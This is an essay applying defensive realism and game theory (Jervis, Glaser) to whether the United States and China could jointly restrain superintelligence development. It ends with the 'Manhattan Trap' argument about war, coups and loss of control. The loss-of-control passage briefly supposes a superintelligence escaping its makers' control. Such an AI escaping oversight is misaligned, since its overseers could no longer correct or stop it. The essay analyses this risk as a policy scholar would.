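# When Rival AI Powers Could Cooperate: The Conditions Set by Defensive Realism

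## The security dilemma between rival states

Defensive realism is the theory that states in a world without a common government seek security above all, and that restraint is sometimes the best way to get it. In 2026 it bears on whether the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, could each rationally hold back in developing the most advanced systems, or must press on for fear that the other will. Much of the reasoning comes from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which the American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote with armies, navies and nuclear missiles in mind.

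"When Rival AI Powers Could Cooperate" starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, which means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws, not that there is disorder. A citizen who fears a neighbour can call the police, but a state that fears a neighbour can rely only on itself and its allies. A state can therefore trust a rival's promise to disarm only as far as the rival has reasons to keep it, and governments that are content with what they have may still end up armed against each other.

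In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states often have no equally harmless way to protect themselves. Some scholars use the term more narrowly. The political scientists Yoder and Haynes reserve it for cases where states that mean each other no harm come into conflict through misplaced distrust.

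The wider definition fits Jervis's naval example better. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that such ships could serve only to attack them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became the stronger, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges the British objection half correct. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that Britain could threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel between the two. German distrust of the British navy was therefore not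 simply a mistake, whether or not Britain meant to pose a threat.

### Why the term fits the AI rivalry

In an early paper on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that AI would sharpen the dilemma between Washington and Beijing because neither could know how the other would use it in battle or how powerful it would eventually become. The possible stakes have grown since, because several firms now aim at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and some writers think the first state to have it could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this possibility alone risks an intense security dilemma, although they add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

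The suspicion is mutual. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In the same report, Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Beijing regards calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. The state-run Global Times, in *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, describes a loop much like the naval one, in which American restrictions push China to build up its own technology, and Washington then sees the build-up as a new threat and restricts further. A security dilemma, unlike a simple contest, requires some shared fear, and the two governments do fear some of the same things. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that both worry about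 AI's part in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The competing governments depend on firms. Militaries developed most earlier weapons themselves, whereas companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek in China, build the leading AI systems and sell them for civilian use. Officials in one country may therefore interpret business plans in the other as government moves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion announced by Alibaba's chief executive. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the plan to argue that a halt by America alone would give China an enormous advantage. In February 2026, the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies, according to The Cipher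 Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. A security dilemma can still arise, because it requires only that one side's progress make the other less safe.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

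Jervis uses two games to show when states in this position can cooperate. The first, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, the group traps a stag and all eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so each would rather cooperate if the others do. With two states, the game has four possible outcomes. The second game, the prisoner's dilemma, has the same four outcomes, but the states rank them differently. In the table, 1 marks the outcome a state likes best.

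| Outcome for a given state | In an AI race | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC: both cooperate | Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| DC: it defects alone | It races while the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| DD: both defect | Both race | 3 | 3 |
| CD: it cooperates alone | It holds back while the rival races | 4 | 4 |

The stag hunt (also called a trust dilemma) and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how states rank their top two outcomes. In a stag hunt, a state defects only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also defects for gain, and would do so even if it were certain that the other side would cooperate. If the prisoner's dilemma is played only once, the only rational move is to defect. If the players expect to meet again indefinitely, Jervis argues, the game comes to resemble the stag hunt, because each would give up the power to defect if the other lost it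 too. This argument is weaker for AI if a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Rivals would then have no next round in which to punish the winner.

Officials have reasoned this way without using game theory. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it gained; if only Russia built, Britain was much worse off; if both built, Britain had spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The writer concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. House Speaker Mike Johnson omitted the same case in September 2026 when he said that rushing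 AI regulations into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". He compared racing only with the United States holding back alone. He may believe that joint restraint is unachievable, but that is a judgement about how likely China is to cooperate, and it needs a separate argument.

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country would keep racing even if it knew that the other had stopped. Alex Capri, a lecturer in Singapore quoted by CBS News, calls it a prisoner's dilemma because each country speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. But that fear is just as strong in a stag hunt, so it doesn't show which of the two games the race is.

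*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) meets that test by construction. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a coefficient of rivalry. Every gain in a state's own capability therefore raises its security whatever the rival does, and a state that slows down for safety always loses security. This result depends on the formula having no term for the harm a state would suffer if it lost control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, include that harm, along with the dangers of war and domestic tyranny, and conclude that the rivals face a stag hunt.

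In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues get both kinds of result from a single model. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and consider the harm from catastrophe modest compared with the value of victory, the only stable outcome is a race. As the perceived harm rises, a joint pause can become stable too, although each side still needs some assurance that the other will keep to it. Roussel and colleagues did not estimate the perceived harm from evidence. In their model, the game the states face depends not only on the technology and the rivalry but also on how bad their leaders believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would be.

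### The fear of being exploited

Of the four payoffs, Jervis gives the most weight to CD, because the fear of cooperating alone "most strongly drives the security dilemma". A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States are usually less vulnerable than a hungry man, and Jervis thinks this is one of the main reasons international life is not bloodier. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding.

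After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and had a stable government, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and deal with an aggressor once one had emerged. Austria could not protect itself without threatening other states. It had strong powers on its borders and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

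The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on the same point. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". People who expect AI to give a decisive strategic advantage make the same argument as the advocates, that a state that held back alone could lose its independence for good. Jervis says the worst possible result of CD, in which one state cooperates and the other defects, is loss of sovereignty. He adds that ideological differences make the prospect worse, which applies fairly strongly to Washington and Beijing.

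He finds three ways to make cooperation likelier:

- Make cooperating more attractive, by raising the gains of joint cooperation (CC) or by cutting the loss of a state that cooperates alone (CD). Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival would have less to fear.
- Make defecting less attractive, by shrinking what a state can win by exploiting the other (DC) or by raising the cost of mutual defection (DD). This can go too far. If both sides come to fear DD more than being exploited, while each still hopes to exploit the other, they are playing "Chicken", and each will try to frighten the other into backing down.
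- Raise each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. Inspection helps, and so does splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

The advice to take small steps assumes that no single act of cheating would be decisive, but people who fear a sudden AI breakthrough reject that assumption. Jervis also concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful.

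### How much trust is enough

The numbers in Jervis's games are only rankings. If the payoffs are real quantities instead, with higher numbers better, one can calculate how confident a state must be before it should cooperate. Let *p* be the probability, as the state sees it, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice when

*p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD > *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD

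Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice in a stag hunt:

**trust threshold = (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]**

DD − CD is what a state loses if it trusts a rival that then defects. CC − DC is what it loses if it defects against a rival that would have cooperated. The threshold is high when a state loses much more from mistaken trust than from mistaken suspicion.

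| Case | CC | DC | DD | CD | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cooperating alone is a disaster | 4 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 0.92 |
| The same, with larger gains from joint restraint | 10 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 0.63 |
| Cooperating alone is a disaster, and a joint race is almost as bad | 4 | 3 | −9 | −10 | 0.50 |

In the first row, an even chance that the rival will cooperate is enough for the state to cooperate. The second row changes only how much the state loses if it is exploited. The state still likes joint cooperation best, but it now needs to be about 92 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. The last row bears most directly on AI. If a race would probably end in ruin for both sides, a state loses little more by holding back alone, and the threshold falls back to 50 percent.

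Suppose instead that DC rises to 5 while CC stays at 4, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state certain that its rival will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so in a single round no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman reach the same idea without the formula: a state will defect if the probability of the other's cooperation falls below a critical level, and that level drops as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. The payoffs in their table, read in the order that matches their description of the game, are CC = 10, DC = 2, DD = 1 and CD = 0, which gives a threshold of only 0.11. Another of their examples points the other way. In it, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United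 States does not. If the two outcomes are equally disastrous, the United States should hold back only when it is more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint. It is 80 percent sure, so it builds. Neither set of numbers is an estimate. The first makes a joint race nearly as bad as being exploited, while the second gives the leader a 90 percent chance of keeping control. People who disagree that much about payoffs will not resolve their disagreement by discussing how far to trust China.

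Each side also has its own threshold, and joint restraint requires both to meet theirs. Doubt reinforces itself because a government that voices suspicion gives its rival a reason to expect defection, and the rival's preparations then seem to confirm the suspicion.

A state can also trust too much. Jervis observes that people alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender, as the British did when they treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Realists disagree about how much weight to give this danger. Offensive realists hold that states can never be sure of others' intentions and so should seek as much power as they can. Defensive realists reply that seeking so much power alarms states that only wanted to be safe, and that the risk of restraint depends on circumstances, above all on whether defending is easier than attacking.

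## The conditions Jervis and Glaser set for cooperation

For any pair of rivals, Jervis asks whether defending is easier than attacking and whether an observer can tell arms meant for defense from arms meant for attack. He argues that the answers largely determine whether states that only want to be safe can arm without frightening each other. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist who developed the theory from the 1990s onwards, added what each state knows about the other's motives. He concluded that a purely self-interested state will sometimes do best to hold back.

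### Attack, defense and arms races

Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack first or wait to be attacked.

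Jervis argues that the course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense. If fifty cents is enough and a state adds $100 million to its forces, its rival can restore its own security with $50 million. The first state answers with $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero, adding up to $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the replies run to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and keep growing until one state runs out of money. (The figures are an illustration; Jervis makes the argument in words.) Where defense has a large advantage, a state can keep far smaller forces than its neighbor and ignore most of what the neighbor buys.

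In a crisis, states' behavior depends on whether it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first gives an advantage, a state that thinks war is coming has a reason to start it, and it knows its rival is reasoning the same way. Jervis compares this to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon. If waiting is better, a frightened state strengthens its defenses, and both sides can do so at once.

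Jervis finds both effects in Europe before 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and statesmen expected the next one to be the same. They therefore recruited allies in peacetime, because there would be no time to find them once war began, and raised their arms budgets sharply whenever a rival did. In the summer of 1914 each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage. If the powers had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

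Britain and France expected the next war to be a stalemate like the last, so they concluded that they could safely keep a relaxed military posture. That would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany was not, and it looked for a way around the stalemate. Leaders before both world wars acted on the offense-defense balance they expected, and both times the fighting surprised them. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), also cites James Fearon's argument that the frequency of war over broad historical periods runs counter to what offense-defense theory predicts.

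Rivals can also shift the balance toward defense by agreement. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then hope to beat the American fleet only near its own shores, while an American fleet sent against Japan would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. A Japanese diplomat later described the goal as having a strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The drawback was that Japan could still have taken the Philippines.

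### Telling defensive arms from offensive ones

According to Jervis, an advantage for defense only eases the security dilemma, but a clear difference between offensive and defensive arms nearly abolishes it, because a state can then make itself safer without making others less safe. Security seekers can recognise each other by the weapons they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. Until it starts building them, the others need not keep their defenses high. If all the states are content with what they have, they can also ban offensive weapons.

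For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts and fixed guns fit that description, as does the broad gauge of Russia's railways, which complicated supply for any army that crossed the border, including Russia's own. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are at the other extreme, as most delegates to the interwar disarmament conferences agreed. Many weapons fall in between. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only when the other side's planes come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

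When both sides have a use for the same weapon, it helps to ask which side would still want it if the other had none. French tanks, properly concentrated, could have stopped the German breakthrough of 1940. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them regardless, because nothing else could break the French lines.

A state that seeks only security may still want offensive weapons, however. Following Jervis, Glaser gives four reasons: defense may cost too much because offense has a large advantage, the state may have promised to protect distant allies, it may have to retake ground lost at the start of a war, or it may think the threat of a counterattack will help deter war. Aggressors also buy defenses. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once Germany's western forts kept France out, the countries of Central Europe would begin to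 think differently about their foreign policies.

States often judge a rival's intentions by how heavily it arms as well as by the type of weapons it chooses. When Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked what more it could want arms for. His suspicion was correct, but the same reasoning goes wrong when a state arms heavily out of fear. Jervis thinks this error is especially likely because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

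### The four worlds

The answers to the two questions combine into four possible worlds. Jervis describes a nuclear version of each and gives a historical case or period for three of them.

| Situation | What a security seeker should do | Historical example | Nuclear version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offense ahead, arms look alike ("doubly dangerous") | Arm early, find allies in advance, be ready to strike first | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Vulnerable missiles aimed at the other side's missiles |
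| Defense ahead, arms look alike | Keep moderate forces, react slowly, watch how much the rival spends | Most periods of history | Well-protected land missiles, with no belief in limited nuclear war |
| Offense ahead, arms look different | Buy defensive arms if it can afford them, and watch for offensive ones | None | Missile submarines that the other side can hunt down |
| Defense ahead, arms look different ("doubly stable") | Buy defensive arms only | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons | Missile submarines that the other side cannot find, with no belief in limited nuclear war |

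A state that follows Jervis's advice for the doubly dangerous world behaves just like an aggressor. Britain and Germany were in many respects natural allies, but they became enemies. Jervis acknowledges that his theory fits this case imperfectly, because Germany's ill-chosen policy deserves much of the blame and the theory cannot easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

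When defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a state can learn about its rival's intentions from its rival's spending. A state that is content to have fewer arms than its likely enemy shows that it lacks the ability or the wish to change the status quo by force, at least for now. High spending is harder to interpret, because it may come from an aggressor or from a frightened state that would disarm if others conciliated it but will match them if they confront it. Jervis relies on empathy and skilful diplomacy to tell the two apart.

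When offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, there may be no security dilemma but still considerable danger. If the advantage is modest, a state can buy defenses that threaten nobody and wait for the warning that a rival's offensive weapons would give. If it is large, even a state satisfied with the status quo may attack rather than risk waiting. Jervis adds that a state may not see how threatening its own weapons look to a rival. For example, being able to hunt a rival's missile submarines would make a state's own cities safer. A state that knows it would never exploit that safety is likely to assume that its rival knows this too, and so will develop the means to hunt the submarines without expecting to cause alarm.

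Jervis's historical example of the doubly stable world is his least convincing. He says Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have belonged there if its leaders had understood the available technology, since even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself safe behind defenses. But he says in the same article that for most of the years between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War, nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe. If that was still true in the 1900s, understanding the machine gun would have moved the powers only into the world where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive arms look alike. That would still have been a large improvement, and may have been enough to slow the rush to mobilize.

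### Why nuclear deterrence counts as defense

Jervis classes nuclear weapons as favoring defense if both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker in return. No one can reliably defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but attacking is pointless when the attacker will be destroyed too.

He reaches this classification by asking whether mutual deterrence has the same effects on rivals as a strong defense would, and he finds four that match:

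- Security is cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.
- Both sides can have it at once.
- It survives large changes in what the other side builds, because a state can protect its retaliatory force for much less than the rival must spend trying to threaten it.
- In a crisis nobody gains by going first.

The usual classification of weapons is then reversed. Weapons aimed at cities become defensive, since a state would use them only to answer an attack on itself or its closest allies. Defenses for cities become offensive, because a state that could protect its own people could threaten others without fear of retaliation. This was one reason for the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems. Land-based missiles remain ambiguous, because a government can use them either to retaliate or to destroy the other side's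 missiles in their silos. Missile submarines are far less ambiguous, because their missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond.

Jervis considers two objections. Third countries may read the number of warheads as a sign of power and will, in which case falling behind hurts a state even if deterrence holds. And a state with more missiles might fight a slow, limited nuclear war that wears down the other's forces without provoking all-out retaliation. He answers that both depend heavily on what leaders believe, and that American officials could weaken those beliefs by saying consistently that extra missiles are a waste of money and that no nuclear war would stay limited. This answer is weaker than the rest of his argument because it makes a technical condition depend on what a rival thinks. Jervis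 also admits that deterrence protects the homeland better than it protects anything else, and that rivals may compete to look resolute over everything else.

### Glaser's three groups of variables

Jervis's worlds describe the situation a state is in. Glaser's theory also considers what the state wants and knows. His *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) sorts the influences on a state's choice of strategy into three groups: its motives, the material facts that determine what its armed forces can do, and its information, most importantly about its rival's motives.

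A state may be motivated by security or greed, and greedy states usually want security too. Glaser chose the word "greedy" because the usual terms, "expansionist" and "aggressive", don't distinguish between two reasons for expanding. A security seeker may take territory because it feels unsafe, whereas a greedy state would want the territory even if it felt perfectly safe.

The material group combines power, meaning a state's resources relative to its rival's, with the offense-defense balance. A state learns little from either alone. If a dollar of defense offsets four dollars of attack, a state with a third of its rival's resources can hold out even when the rival spends everything on attacking, but it cannot if a dollar offsets only two. Glaser therefore does not accept the usual offensive realist view that gaining power always makes a state safer.

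The three groups determine whether a state's confidence in its rival reaches the trust threshold. A state's motives determine whether it prefers joint restraint or would rather exploit the other side. The material facts largely determine how much it would lose if the rival cheated and how much it would suffer in a race. It uses information to estimate how likely the rival is to cooperate. The groups also affect each other. For example, strong defense lowers the threshold and also raises the estimate, because a frightened rival has less reason to defect.

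### Restraint as self-help

Realists use the term self-help for each state's need to provide for its own protection, and many assumed that it means competition. Glaser disputed this in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), subtitled *Cooperation as Self-Help*. A state can also protect itself by making an arms agreement or deciding not to build a weapon. It should choose whichever course leaves it safer, which requires comparing the risks of competing with those of cooperating.

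The familiar risk of cooperating is that the rival may cheat and gain a lead before anyone notices. Racing also carries risks, which governments often leave out of their calculations. A state may lose the race and end up further behind than an agreement would have left it. It may win a lead that the rival soon closes, leaving both with a weapon that makes attack easier. Its build-up may also succeed militarily but frighten the rival so much that it becomes harder to deter. A state that counts only the danger of being cheated makes much the same error found in the British memorandum on the Seistan railway. Restraint may be the more cautious policy for a state that cannot be sure of winning and could detect cheating early enough to recover.

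Jervis had explained that a build-up reduces a state's security because others respond. In his 1997 article, Glaser points out that a matching response only cancels the state's gain, which does not explain why the state ends up less safe than before. Something else must also change. For example, the new weapons may favour whoever attacks first, or the rival may come to want a wider buffer of territory or decide that the state is greedy.

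That last possibility leads to the second gap. Jervis thought that states unable to read a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser replies that an observer who has learned nothing new should not change its estimate, and that policies built on the worst case can be needlessly provocative. This makes it harder to explain how two rational security seekers could grow more suspicious of each other. Glaser's answer, taken from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, is that suspicion can grow without either side making a mistake in logic. If country A thinks it even possible that country B already feels safe, then B's new weapons are some evidence that B wants more than safety. A arms in response, and B, which may suppose that A feels safe too, draws the same conclusion about A.

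A security-seeking state normally prefers joint restraint to an advantage. If its rival is greedy, however, the security seeker would be safer with the advantage, so its preferences shift from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma, even though its motive is still security. Glaser reports that some game theorists object that payoffs should not vary with the opponent, and he accepts that a better treatment would need a game with several rounds. Randall Schweller, another realist, goes further and holds that there is no security dilemma at all where a greedy state exists. Glaser disagrees. A peaceful state often cannot tell whether its rival is greedy, or whether it will become greedy later, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

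States sometimes restrain their arms out of self-interest, though not reliably. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition, which saw ample arms restraint over decades, with a nineteenth-century naval competition between Britain and France in which neither side tried arms diplomacy. Its tentative explanations for the difference all rest on self-help. One is whether the rivals used equivalence as the standard for comparing their forces, which would give them something definite to agree on. Two cases cannot settle much, but they count against the idea that self-help leads only to racing.

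John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, objected in a review of Glaser's book that the theory is normative and explains nothing, since it prescribes what states should do and they may do something else. A normative theory is the right kind for judging whether rivals *could* rationally cooperate. Using it to forecast whether they will requires an extra premise, that governments will read their situation correctly and act on that reading, and the history of 1914 gives little support for that.

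### Rational and suboptimal arms races

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) revisits an old dispute about whether arms races cause wars by comparing what states do with what they should do. He considers an arms race rational if building up was the state's best way to protect itself in its circumstances. Such a race may still provoke a war, but Glaser argues that the alternatives were worse. A race is suboptimal if the build-up suited the state's circumstances badly and left it less secure than restraint would have. Glaser thinks these suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely.

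The distinction changes what counts as evidence. Whether a state was wrong to race depends on whether a different policy would have served it better, given what it could reasonably have known about its rival and the weapons of the time. Many arms races have ended in war, but that does not show the racing was a mistake, since a dangerous rival might have caused both. Europe's arms race before 1914 looks suboptimal if Jervis is right that trench warfare favored the defense, because defensive forces would have made each power safer at less risk. A security seeker facing Hitler had good reason to arm.

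The phrase "arms race" is less useful as a criticism because, when two governments are racing, one can be right to do so and the other wrong. People who agree that a race is dangerous may still disagree about whether either side has a better option. To settle that, they would have to argue about the rival's motives and the balance between attack and defense.

### How the conditions depend on one another

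A government cannot just count its favourable conditions, because some of them work only in combination. The clearest case is signalling through the choice of arms. A state that buys only defensive weapons gives its rival some evidence about its motives, since a greedy state would be giving up the means to expand. But this works only if the rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If the same forces serve for attack and defence, a peaceful state and an aggressor will buy the same things, and the rival learns nothing from the purchases.

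The state must also be able to afford to rely on defense alone. Suppose that a state has $100 billion to spend and its rival puts $100 billion into offensive forces. If fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, the state can protect itself for $50 billion without buying offensive weapons. If it takes two dollars, defense alone would cost $200 billion, twice the state's budget. The state may then have to buy offensive weapons to protect itself, and its rival will see it arming to attack. Observers can still tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, but buying offensive weapons no longer distinguishes a greedy state from one that fears attack.

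When offensive and defensive arms look alike, a state can't signal its intentions by choosing defensive ones. It can partly make up for this by buying fewer arms, as Jervis's spending test implies, provided that defense is strong enough for smaller forces to keep it safe. Neither signal is available in the doubly dangerous world, where arms look alike and offense has the advantage, and where security seekers need reassurance most. Signals also reveal less when defense is so strong that conquest is hopeless. Even a greedy state then has little reason to buy offensive arms, so buying defensive ones is weaker evidence of its motives, though its rival also needs less reassurance.

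An aggressive state can prevent cooperation even when material conditions favour it. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defense to dominate and behaved accordingly, and both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications. This did not help, because Germany wanted to change Europe's borders. Favourable material conditions make it safe for security seekers to cooperate and make an aggressor's task harder, but they do not change the aggressor's motives. If defense really has the advantage, they can reduce the harm from mistaking an aggressor for a security seeker.

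### Jervis's later doubts

In 1988, ten years after his original article, Jervis published a critical assessment of the game theory approach he had helped make popular. He argued that the games take each state's preferences as given and do not explain where the preferences came from, how they might change, or how often states really face a prisoner's dilemma. Analysts who concentrate on the choices of individual states also tend to neglect how the issue came to be framed. He thought some of the basic terms troublesome too, including "cooperation", "defection" and the distinction between offense and defense, on which half of his own scheme rests. Glaser, citing that article, describes him as still positive about what game theory could contribute.

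In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis reasons that if it was, the archives should show two governments that feared each other, regretted the conflict, and were held back from settling it mainly by the fear of being exploited. He found some of this. After the mid-1960s, he argues, leaders on both sides kept building nuclear weapons because of "nightmares of inferiority", not in the hope of political gain, and they were eventually willing to accept limits. In Europe, the Soviet Union reduced its own security by arranging its large army for attack. Western governments had to assume the worst and developed more varied nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. A defensive posture would have served Moscow better, as Mikhail Gorbachev later realised.

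The wider Cold War did not meet these conditions. American leaders would have been glad to keep the world as it was. Historians have found no serious Soviet plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko argued in a memorandum that the Politburo adopted in 1967 that the Americans were trying to preserve the status quo and that this was impossible. A government that believes this will not find an offer of mutual security based on existing borders and regimes attractive.

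The nuclear condition also did not work as the 1978 article would suggest. Once both sides had secure retaliatory forces, each should have been able to feel safe and fairly relaxed about the other's gains in distant countries. Jervis concedes that the theory "never convinced the superpowers' leaders". Because a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, American officials thought they had to prove their resolve everywhere. They also believed that one country's fall to communism would encourage others to follow, so they thought they had to meet every challenge. Both beliefs pushed them into competition even where they had no wish to expand.

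Jervis calls the result a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but relative power, technology, uncontrollable events or their own high demands for security make mutual safety unattainable. Better diplomacy can resolve a dilemma that rests on mistrust. In a deep one there are no missed opportunities for radically better relations, and trying to reassure the rival may be wasted effort even though its motives are defensive. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, specialists on the security dilemma, doubt that the term still fits such a situation. Their essay in *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg 2022) also reports a common criticism that dividing states into security seekers and greedy states leaves out those that believe they can be safe only at someone else's expense.

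According to Booth and Wheeler, Jervis's answer was that a state can be a security seeker on one issue and greedy on another, or change over time. The superpowers shared an interest in controlling nuclear weapons and sometimes acted on it, while each kept trying to weaken the other elsewhere. The 2001 article argues that such periods of eased tension could not end the Cold War. It ended only after Gorbachev stopped seeing international politics as a class struggle.

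## The case that AI rivals can cooperate

The strongest case for joint restraint on superintelligence is that a race would endanger every state in it, including the winner, so a government that cared only about its own survival should prefer a joint halt to victory. This case does not start from the premise that defense has the advantage.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting, for the sake of argument, the two main beliefs of those who advocate racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made an influential case for racing in 2024, wrote that its owners would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" have it. The other is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman then ask what a state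 that holds both beliefs should expect from a race.

Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it came as a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since no state can dominate a rival that can still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that expects superintelligence to meet both conditions should also expect three dangers.

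The first is war. A rival that is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to stop the project before it is finished. It might gamble on a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack:

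- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide the project, but that is unlikely given its size, its power use and the number of people involved. Even the Manhattan Project leaked.
- China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Spying does not solve the problem either, because China keeps pace if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

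The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that anyone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage should consider loss of control both worse and more likely than other people do. A system that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Losing control would also be more likely, because a sudden leap in capabilities would leave little time to develop new methods of control and a race would draw researchers away from that work.

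Finally, a race could destroy the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Racing also requires secrecy and speed, so the public would have little say in how the system was built or used.

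Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first itself, which makes the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But the two governments don't have equal reason to fear these dangers. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear that whoever ran the project could overthrow them.

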